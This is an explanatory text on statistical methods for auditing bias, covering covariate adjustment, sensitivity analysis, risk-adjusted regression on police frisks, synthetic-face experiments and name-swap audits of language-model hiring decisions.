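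An appendix to the study shows more directly what the missing scores were worth. It adds the covariates in stages, using a slightly broader sample:

| Held fixed | Black-white gap in denial rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 points |
| County and month, loan amount, income, co-applicant | 8.4 points |
| The same, plus credit score | 5.0 points |
| The same, plus debt relative to income and loan relative to property value | 3.2 points |
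| The same, plus lender | 2.7 points |

Controlling for credit scores alone removed 3.4 of the 8.4 points that would have remained after adjusting for the older public data. No row uses exactly The Markup's covariates, so the rows don't show how much its estimate would have changed. Precision may also matter, because The Markup sorted debt-to-income ratios into four broad categories, while Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants whose ratios were within one percentage point of each other over most of the range. Broad categories make the covariate noisy, so adjusting for them misses some of the difference in applicants' ratios.

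The lenders' objection was therefore largely right, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. With a white denial rate of 8%, the remaining gap of two percentage points still means a quarter more denials. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, used nearly all US mortgage applications and also found that gaps shrank after adjusting for creditworthiness. They called the remaining gaps "economically meaningful".

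### What explains the last two points

Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the remaining gap overstates discrimination, because their data lack some risk factors, such as applicants' cash reserves. The underwriting software uses those factors but has no access to race, and it recommended against Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than against white applicants with the same recorded characteristics. Black applicants must therefore have looked riskier in ways the researchers could not observe. This evidence supports their argument much less for the other groups. The software's unexplained gap was about zero for Hispanic applicants and 0.2 points for Asian applicants, yet lenders denied both groups more often than similar white applicants.

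They also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants, with a correlation of 0.63, and the most lenient lenders had gaps close to zero. We would expect this pattern if Black applicants more often fell short on unrecorded factors that strict lenders care about, but also if every lender treated Black applicants as slightly riskier than they are. A slight bias changes more decisions at a lender where more applicants are close to the cut-off. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for missing risk factors than it first appears.

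The factor missing from the records may itself result from unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. In a separate survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. If lenders give Black applicants less help with the forms, a researcher who adjusted for whether applications were complete would remove part of the discrimination from the estimate.

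In the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version, Bhutta and colleagues still put the unexplained gap at 1 to 2 points and say that unobserved risk factors explain it "at least partially". That wording seems right to me for Black applicants but a little strong for the others.

### How strong a hidden covariate would have to be

An auditor who can't record a covariate can still calculate how strong its effect would have to be to explain a gap. This is called sensitivity analysis, and the omitted-variable formula gives a simple version. To explain a gap of 2 percentage points, a hidden risk factor that raises the chance of denial by 10 points would have to be 20 points more common among Black applicants than among otherwise similar white applicants. If the factor raised the chance of denial by 40 points, it would have to be only 5 points more common.

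It takes judgement to decide whether there is a hidden factor strong enough to explain the gap, but this is a narrower question than whether "something" might explain it. A common benchmark for that strength is the strongest covariate in the data. If the hidden factor would have to be much stronger than, say, credit score, the gap is hard to attribute to it.

An auditor can sometimes bound the gap without assuming anything about how strong the hidden factors are. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, consider a scarce treatment that should go to the people who would die without it. Doctors may know things about their patients that aren't in the records, so a difference in treatment rates might reflect a difference in need.

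In their example, 90 of 100 patients would die if untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients in need were treated, or 44% to 56%. If a second group of 100 patients also has 90 in need but doctors treat only 20, then 11% to 22% of those in need were treated. The first group's rate is at least 22 percentage points higher, whatever the doctors knew.

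The auditor needs to know how many patients would have died without treatment, but can't observe this directly in patients who were treated. Byun and colleagues estimate it from records made before the treatment existed. They assume that patients with the same recorded characteristics faced the same risk in both periods, and that the patients who needed treatment had a similar mix of characteristics. A new variant of a virus could violate the first assumption.

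The limits can also be too wide to be useful. If only 10 of the 100 patients were in need and doctors treated 50, they could have treated anywhere from none to all of the 10. Splitting patients by recorded covariates helps, because some subgroups will have a very high or very low risk, which makes their limits tighter. When the limits are still too wide, the auditor can assume a maximum strength for the hidden factors.

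Byun and colleagues applied this to Paxlovid, a treatment for COVID-19. They found racial inequity in who received it, and hidden factors as strong as the important recorded ones could not explain that inequity. A hidden factor could still explain it, but would have to be stronger than those.

### When almost no girls choose the boys' topic

Suppose the auditor has perfect topic labels, but 99% of boys write on topic A and 99% of girls on topic B. An audit of 600 essays would contain 297 boys and 3 girls on topic A, and the reverse on topic B. The effective sample is about 3 essays per topic, or 6 in total, compared with 97 in the original example.

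The adjusted gender gap would have a margin of error of about ±0.46 points, wider than the entire penalty on topic A. The same audit could still show that boys on topic A score about 0.3 points lower than girls on topic B, relative to what they deserve, with a margin of ±0.09. The auditor would know that the scores were biased, but not how much of the bias came from gender and how much from topic.

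The division depends entirely on six students, who may be unusual in other ways. Matching the precision of the original example would take nearly 10,000 essays of the same mix. Collecting more essays of the rare kind would be much more efficient. Another 100 essays by girls on topic A would raise the effective sample on that topic from 3 to about 76.

A regression can conceal the problem because it produces an estimate even when the groups don't overlap at all. Imagine a grader that takes 0.1 points off every essay shorter than 300 words and ignores everything else. All the boys write 100 to 299 words and all the girls write 300 to 500. Within each group, an extra word makes no difference to the error, so a standard regression on gender and length would estimate that length has no effect and that boys lose 0.1 points for their gender. The auditor has adjusted for the right covariate and still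 gets a false attribution, because the regression assumes that length has a linear effect and there are no essays of the same length by both boys and girls to test that assumption.

Before trusting an adjusted gap, an auditor should check how many people from each group have similar covariate values. If hardly any do, the auditor should report that the effects of gender and the covariate can't be separated using these data.

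### A theorem about continuous covariates

Covariates such as essay length or income cause another difficulty, even when the groups overlap well. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) studied tests of whether two variables are related among cases with the same value of a third. In an audit, such a test would check whether the grader's errors are related to gender among essays with the same value of the covariate.

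An auditor would like a test that gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, whatever the relationship between gender, the covariate and the errors. Shah and Peters proved that if the covariate is continuous, any test with this guarantee will also detect a real gender bias at most 5% of the time, which is no better than flagging gender at random at that rate. The result holds for every kind of bias and any sample size.

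No two essays have exactly the same value of a continuous covariate, so the auditor can never compare a boy and a girl whose values match exactly. Suppose the covariate is a measure of vocabulary, recorded to many decimal places. In principle, the distant decimals could differ between boys and girls, and the grader could respond to those decimals. Such a grader could produce almost the same data as one that responds to gender, so a test that must never wrongly flag the first grader can rarely flag the second.

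The theorem does not apply to essay topic, which has only three values. The auditor can test for a gender gap within each topic and combine the results, as in the Mantel-Haenszel method. The auditor can also test with a continuous covariate by sorting it into bands, but people within a band may still differ in that covariate.

For continuous covariates, an auditor has to rule out some of the strange possibilities. Shah and Peters offer a test, the generalised covariance measure, that does this in a fairly transparent way. For the essay grader, it would work like this:

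1. Predict each writer's gender from the covariates, and subtract the prediction from the real value (1 for a boy, 0 for a girl).
2. Predict the grader's error on each essay from the covariates, and subtract that prediction too.
3. Multiply the two remainders for each essay, and test whether the products average zero.

If boys get lower scores than the covariates would predict, the average product will be negative. The test is valid if both predictions are accurate enough that their mean squared errors, multiplied together, shrink faster than one divided by the number of essays. With 10,000 essays, that could mean predictions that typically miss the true average by well under 0.1. Good regression methods can achieve this if the averages change smoothly with the covariates. Most auditors would accept that assumption for essay length, but it fails for the grader with a sudden penalty below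 300 words.

Like the common odds ratio, the test can miss biases that cancel out.

An auditor who knows the probability of each gender at every value of the covariates can also run a usable test by comparing the real data with copies in which they have redrawn the genders from those probabilities. In ordinary data, they would have to estimate the probabilities, which again requires the smoothness assumption.

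I think adjusted audits are still worth doing despite the theorem, because the cases that defeat every test are mostly bizarre. But when the covariates are continuous, the claim "our test controls false positives at 5%" always depends on an assumption about how the covariates work, and the auditor should state that assumption.

### Adjusting away a real bias

The failures so far come from too little adjustment. Included-variable bias is instead the distortion caused by adjusting for a covariate that is irrelevant to the decision or itself reflects discrimination.

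Imagine that the school uses another program to pick students for an advanced writing class. It relies on teachers' ratings of each student's effort. Boys and girls work equally hard, but the teachers rate 80% of girls and only 40% of boys as high-effort. The program admits 70% of students with a high rating and 20% of students with a low one:

| | High rating | Low rating | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
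| Boys with this rating | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Girls with this rating | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Boys admitted | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Girls admitted | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

An auditor who adjusts for the effort rating finds no gap, just as they would after adjusting for topic in the essay example. But here boys miss out because teachers underrate them for being boys. The program does treat equally rated students alike, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that there is no discrimination in who gets into the class.

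As in the case of the grader that learned its topic penalty from biased raters, the auditor needs to know where the ratings came from, or at least whether they predict something that matters, such as how well students do in the class.

Jung and colleagues take a historical example from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited the number of eligible Black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that the requirement was unlawful because it had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shrunk the racial gap, and the company could have presented that as a defence, even though the diploma requirement was itself in dispute.

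### Risk-adjusted regression and 2.2 million police stops

Jung and colleagues propose to let covariates count only as far as they predict what the decision is supposed to be about. They call this risk-adjusted regression, and they tested it on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who has stopped someone may also frisk them, which means patting down their outer clothing, if the officer suspects a weapon. The method has three steps:

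1. Use everything on record, including race, to estimate the probability that a frisk would find a weapon on each person.
2. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated probability. No other covariate enters this comparison.
3. Check how far the answer could move if officers saw signs of a weapon that they did not record.

In step 1, they trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate the risk for everyone police stopped in 2010 and 2011. They included race in the model because a risk estimate that ignores a real difference between groups would be wrong for both groups and would distort the comparison in step 2.

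Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The results depended heavily on what the regression held fixed:

| Held fixed | Odds of a frisk, Black compared with white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Nearly every recorded covariate | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
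| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for nearly every covariate removed most of the gap. One covariate was whether the officer had noted "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. If officers note such movements more often for Black pedestrians and then frisk them for it, adjusting for this covariate hides the resulting disparity in frisks.

Adjusting for risk instead made the gap larger than the raw one. Among people whom police stopped, an estimated 2.7% of white people were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people. If officers had frisked according to risk, they would have frisked white people more often.

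Jung and colleagues simulated stops in which the decision to frisk depended on the recorded covariates but never directly on race. The regression with all the covariates correctly found almost no difference by race. Risk-adjusted regression correctly found odds ratios of about 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers were responding to things that had little to do with weapons. The first regression tests for decisions based on race itself, and the second for racial gaps that risk can't justify. An auditor who reports one as the other will reach the wrong conclusion even if the calculations are correct.

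In the third step, they assumed that a hidden sign could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and the disparities remained. To check whether tripling was a severe enough test, they went back to the simulation and deleted 20 variables describing why the officer had made the stop. The resulting range still contained the true answer. A revised version of the paper, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, instead uses a single number that is easier to interpret, the average difference between people's true and estimated risk.

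The method requires a measurable goal and assumes that it is the only legitimate one. Jung and colleagues adjusted for location because police might argue that frisks deter crime more in some neighbourhoods. The risk estimates come only from people whom officers frisked, so they could be wrong for people they stopped but did not frisk. The comparison also does not test whether the stops themselves were biased. The lower rate of weapons among Black and Hispanic people weakly suggests that police stopped them on less evidence.

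Risk-adjusted regression would flag gender again in the essay grader. A grader should give each essay the score it deserves, so if topic has nothing to do with quality, the method would correctly report the 0.165-point gap as unjustified, even though the grader does not respond to gender.

### Whether to adjust for a disputed covariate

People often disagree about whether a covariate is legitimate. Jung and colleagues mention postcodes in lending. A postcode can stand in for race because American neighbourhoods are segregated, but it may also contain information relevant to a loan.

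The case for adjusting is that when a relevant covariate is left out, the decision-maker is blamed for differences they did not create. Adjusting also helps a developer see where to look, which in the writing class is at the effort ratings.

Redlining shows how adjustment can hide a real bias. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. Comparing Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood would have revealed no discrimination, because lenders discriminated by neighbourhood.

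As a compromise, Ayres suggested including the covariate but capping its effect at a justifiable level. In the writing class, a high rating raises the chance of admission by 50 points. Suppose the ratings predict later success well enough to justify only 10. The shares of boys and girls with high ratings differ by 40 percentage points, so the ratings justify 0.40 × 10 = 4 points of the admission gap, and the other 16 points remain. Finding a cap that both sides will accept is difficult. Risk-adjusted regression avoids this problem by estimating from outcomes how much each covariate should count, but an auditor can use it only when outcome data are available.

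Otherwise, the best option seems to be to report both the raw and the adjusted figures, as Pfohl and colleagues recommend. In the writing class, the gap is 20 points overall and zero among students with the same rating. With both figures, the school can see that the dispute is entirely about the ratings, which it couldn't see from either one alone.

One objection to reporting both raw and adjusted figures is that people can quote whichever they prefer. With a dozen disputed covariates, there are thousands of possible adjusted figures, and a company could search for the smallest. Choosing the covariates before looking at the results would prevent most of this. A more serious problem is that readers may assume the true figure lies between the two. In the New York data, the raw odds were 1.7 and the adjusted odds were 1.2, but the figure for people of equal risk was about 2. An audit should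 therefore explain which comparison each figure measures.

The mortgage study illustrates why both the raw and adjusted gaps are useful. The adjusted gap of 2 points matters to a regulator who suspects that lenders treat similar applicants differently. The other 7 points of the raw gap come mostly from differences in credit scores, debts and other recorded risks, which Bhutta and colleagues say may partly result from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the job market. Stricter enforcement against lenders would do little to reduce those 7 points, and they conclude that policies to improve applicants' credit records, or the way credit agencies measure them, might do more.

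## Experimental audits: changing the attribute while holding the covariate fixed

An auditor who can submit cases to a model can build test essays in which gender and topic vary independently, instead of relying on the essays that boys and girls happened to write. This removes the correlation from the test data, so the auditor doesn't have to adjust for it afterward. It also keeps constant features that nobody recorded, which adjustment can't do.

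### Two experiments on the essay grader

The grader in the running example has no access to the writer's gender, but suppose the auditor doesn't know that. The grader might be a language model that reads the whole file, including a cover sheet with the student's gender. The auditor submits an essay with "girl" on the cover sheet, submits it again with "boy", and compares the scores. Any difference beyond random variation must come from the stated gender, because nothing else changed.

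A second experiment keeps the cover sheet the same and changes the topic from B to A. Together, the two experiments distinguish graders that an ordinary audit by gender confuses:

| Grader | Effect of changing "girl" to "boy" | Effect of changing topic B to A | Boys minus girls in real essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 0.3 points off topic A | 0 | −0.3 | −0.165 |
| Takes 0.165 points off boys | −0.165 | 0 | −0.165 |
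| Takes 0.3 points off topic A and gives boys 0.165 extra | +0.165 | −0.3 | 0 |

The gender experiment needs few essays, because differences between essays cancel out within each pair. Suppose the same essay's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. With 50 essays, each submitted twice, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.02, compared with 0.058 when adjusting for topic with 600 essays.

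An experimental audit also works when every boy writes on topic A and every girl on topic B, because the auditor can label an essay about topic B "boy" and see whether the result changes.

Changing the topic is harder because it means rewriting the essay, which may make it better or worse. Suppose an essay on topic B deserves 4.0 and gets 4.0, while the version on topic A deserves 3.8 and gets 3.5. The score fell by 0.5 points, but only 0.3 of that is the grader's error. The auditor therefore needs human raters to score both versions.

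### Synthetic faces

Researchers who audit face-analysis software have the same difficulty, because it is hard to change one feature of a face and leave the rest alone. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a face, using existing photographs from the websites of six national parliaments in northern Europe and Africa. Error rates were significantly higher for dark-skinned women than for other groups.

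In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) pointed out that skin tone was correlated with hair length in these portraits. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. A program could ignore skin tone but misclassify 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women. If 70% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women had short hair, its error rate would be 9 percentage points higher for dark-skinned women (0.15 × 0.60).

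To separate the two features, they made their own faces:

1. Generate a random face with an image generator.
2. Edit it into a set of eight, with every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
3. Have five people rate each image on gender, skin tone, hair length, age and several other features. Their view of the gender counts as the correct answer.
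4. Run the gender classifier on the images and see which features go with its mistakes.

They made 1,000 sets. After they removed images that looked fake, ambiguous or under-age, 5,335 of the 8,000 faces remained.

They tested two classifiers they had trained themselves. On a copy of the parliamentary benchmark, both did worst on dark-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the synthetic faces, the classifiers again made more mistakes on women than on men, and did worse on women with short hair. Changing skin tone made no consistent difference. In a regression on all the rated features, gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup had significant effects, but skin tone had a negligible effect.

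The audit of photographs suggests fixing the bias by adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while the experimental audit suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

However, the generator sometimes changed attributes it was meant to hold fixed. When the researchers lengthened a man's hair, it sometimes added a beard, which may be why long hair didn't cause more mistakes on men. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. A classifier that associates earrings with women would then do unusually well on dark-skinned women, which could hide a real problem with dark skin. Nobody had rated the images for earrings, so the regression couldn't correct for this.

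The researchers, all affiliated with Amazon Web Services, did not test the commercial programs from *Gender Shades* because they wanted models that others could reproduce. Their result shows that a benchmark of this kind can point to the wrong feature, but it doesn't show that skin tone had no effect on the commercial programs.

### A racial gap that remained

A later experiment of the same kind did find a racial gap. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) tested three public models that judge whether two pictures show the same person. They generated 100 faces and edited each into six versions, one male and one female for each of three racial appearances (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of all 600 faces in the same way.

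This produced 48,000 pairs of images, and nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person. All three models were most accurate on white faces and less accurate on Black and East Asian faces. The differences between groups were clear when the pose varied and smaller when the lighting varied.

The generator might make Black faces that resemble each other more than white faces do, which would make them harder for any model to tell apart. The human ratings are evidence against this, because Liang and colleagues found no statistical difference between the groups in how similar people judged the pairs to be. They also got similar results after removing the hair from the images.

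This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, which changed skin tone and tested whether models could guess a person's gender rather than recognise them. The later study changed racial appearance as a whole, so its results don't show whether the models struggled with skin tone, facial features or something else that the edits changed. But pose, lighting, age and expression can't explain the gap, since they varied in the same way for every group. As with the rebalanced X-ray test sets, better control removed one racial flag but not another.

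Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited ordinary photographs, dividing people by lighting, image quality and accessories as well as race and age. They found groups whose accuracy was up to 26 percentage points below the overall figure. This method finds failures that an audit by race alone would miss. But the people in one of these groups may still differ from everyone else in hair or pose, so the attributes that define the group may not include the cause of its lower accuracy.

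### Swapping names on job applications

One detail of a text is easy to change, and most experimental audits of hiring models change the applicant's name. Economists had already tested employers this way. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to 14 language models. They wrote pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender, and drew the names from lists of distinctively white and distinctively Black names. Each model then decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone screening.

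Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Across 24,024 pairs, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

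Within a pair, the candidates' qualifications can't explain the difference. However, the name itself may tell the model about more than race.

### What a name signals

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their own audit, many of which came from the 2004 study. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also read other things into the names:

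| Names meant to signal | Read as lower status | Read as foreign-born | Average familiarity | Average ease of pronunciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0% | 0% | 3.95 | 4.60 |
| Black | 56% | 0% | 3.01 | 4.89 |
| Hispanic | Not reported | 95% | 3.95 | 4.74 |

The researchers recruited only ten volunteers, but the differences in status and birthplace are too large to dismiss. A name swap can therefore bring back the confounding that the experiment was meant to remove. Suppose a model ignores race but takes 3 points off any applicant whose name suggests low status. If it links names to status as the volunteers did, Black-named applicants will lose 3 × 0.56, or about 1.7 points, on average. The auditor will report a racial gap caused by the status penalty, as the omitted-variable formula predicts.

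These associations have some basis in real populations. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Hispanic voters whose names look more like white names are concentrated in wealthier neighbourhoods. An auditor who picks unmistakably Hispanic names may therefore also be picking the names of poorer people.

Name lists can also differ in social class by accident. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of housing recommendations, groups its names by the typical education level of the mothers who chose them. In one pool, 11 of 18 names fell in the highest group, compared with none of the 14 in the other.

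Names also go in and out of fashion, so they can suggest a person's age. Giving both candidates the same age, as Gao and colleagues did, should reduce this problem.

Using more names doesn't solve the class problem. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) explains that with one name per group, an auditor can't tell a reaction to the group from a reaction to that particular name. That study used two names per group, and *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender. A larger pool averages out the quirks of individual names, but if the Black names as a whole suggest lower status, the average still contains that difference. Similarly, enlarging an ordinary audit doesn't remove the correlation between the protected attribute and the biased covariate.

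### Does the class signal change decisions?

Class can distort a name-swap audit only if names signal class and the model acts on that signal. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested these two steps separately, comparing ten Chilean surnames strongly associated with the country's elite with ten common ones. It also included ten rare surnames without elite associations, because elite surnames tend to be rare and a model might react to their rarity instead.

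Eight models first estimated how likely people with each surname were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. Seven gave the elite surnames significantly higher estimates than the common ones, with differences of up to 62 percentage points. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. An elite surname had close to zero effect on the scores from most models. For five of the eight, the study ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

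This is reassuring for name-swap audits, because a strong class signal causes no confounding if the model doesn't act on it. But Chilean surnames may not work like American first names, and the applications contained clear evidence of merit. A model given less evidence might rely more on the name.

Another reason to doubt that class explains the hiring results from Morla and colleagues is that, where they found a consistent difference between groups, names signalling white men got the lowest scores. A model that penalised low status would have produced the opposite result.

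Pronunciation is harder to rule out, because the white men's names were among the hardest to say. When the researchers dropped Schroeder, the surname in the hardest name, the result kept its direction in three of four comparisons and grew stronger in two. This is weak evidence against pronunciation as the explanation.

The Hispanic names are a clearer problem because volunteers rated them as foreign-born almost every time. A gap for these names could therefore be a reaction to immigration, and Morla and colleagues rightly decline to interpret it as an effect of race. Separating the two effects would require Hispanic names that sound American-born, or résumés that state where every applicant was born.

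### Other ways an experiment can go wrong

Careless sampling can also reintroduce the correlation. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) submitted 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 40 pairs of names from a validated database and fixed their main test in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

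They then repeated part of the hiring experiment with reworded instructions, and a gap of 0.32 points against Black names seemed to appear. In this smaller sample, however, the Black names had been assigned to weaker applications, the same problem that affects an audit of real essays and that the experiment was designed to avoid. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the applications with the other group's names. When the researchers compared the names on the same applications, the gap was 0.01.

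Chance variation can also mislead an audit, because many models give different answers to the same prompt. An early draft by Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random numbers is on average wider than the range of two, by a factor of about 2.25 if they follow a normal distribution. A model that ignored names would have produced nearly the same ratio.

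Models may also detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, and the models tied them every time. When asked what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were masking a racial preference. They could have tied the applications because they were otherwise identical. To get a usable ranking, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality and balance the names across them.

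### Different signals, different verdicts

Race can also enter a prompt through a direct statement, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared these signals in three models, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor using only one signal would have disagreed with most signals about the gap's direction 32% of the time.

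Some signals of a protected attribute are weak. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified only 9% to 36% of users with Black-associated names as Black, depending on the list of names. If an audit of such a model finds no gap between names, the model may treat the groups equally or may not have connected the names with race.

Dialect can have the opposite problem. OLMo-2 never predicted that a user was Black from a prompt in African American English, yet it had the largest gaps between that dialect and standard English. It was apparently responding to the wording. An auditor who reported these gaps as a reaction to the user's race would make the same mistake as one who attributes a topic penalty to gender. But Black users who write in the dialect would still get different advice.

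Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals and reporting the result for each. An average over names and dialects would hide which one the model reacts to. Reporting them separately also avoids claiming that the model responds to race itself, which these experiments can't establish. If race can't be separated from its correlates, as some scholars argue, changing a name tests the response to the name, and the auditor still has to argue that this is a response to race.

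### What experiments leave out

The essay grader passes an audit that changes only the stated gender, which is the correct result if the question is whether the grader responds to gender. But boys at this school still lose 0.165 points more than girls. The experiment can't detect this gap because the gap comes from differences in topic, which the experiment holds fixed. Similarly, a hiring model that ignores names but marks down graduates of certain colleges would pass every name-swap audit, however few Black applicants it selected.

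The size of the real gap depends on how covariates are distributed among the people who use the system, and test cases usually don't reflect that distribution. Morla and colleagues, for instance, wrote their profiles to include easy and difficult decisions, and they warn against reading their selection rates as estimates for a real population.

Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, show how much the distribution can matter. They used 40,208 fictitious résumés from an earlier experiment on age discrimination by employers. Its designers had listed Spanish equally often on the résumés of younger and older applicants. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones.

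Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers, then removed résumés until 90% of the younger applicants and only 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers tended to favour. To decide who should have got a callback, they changed some of the employers' decisions to remove the estimated effect of age discrimination. Among applicants who should not have got one, they measured how much more often a model selected younger applicants than older ones. In one type of model, this disparity rose from about 0.04 to 0.145, although the employers' treatment of applicants had not changed.

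Part of that increase may be a false attribution. The correction changes decisions until both age groups have the same callback rate. That is reasonable for the original résumés, because the groups were equally qualified by design. But once far more of the younger applicants speak Spanish, we would expect employers who ignore age to call them back more often. The correction then wrongly attributes the advantage of speaking Spanish to youth.

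An auditor can find both the cause and the size of a gap by combining an experiment with records of real use. For the essay grader, the experiments give an effect of 0 for gender and −0.3 for topic, and the school's records show that boys choose topic A 55 percentage points more often than girls. By the omitted-variable formula, the difference in topic choice accounts for the full gap in real scores (0.55 × −0.3 = −0.165). If the real gap had been −0.25, the remaining −0.085 would have to come from something the auditor had not yet varied, such as essay length, which the next experiment could test.
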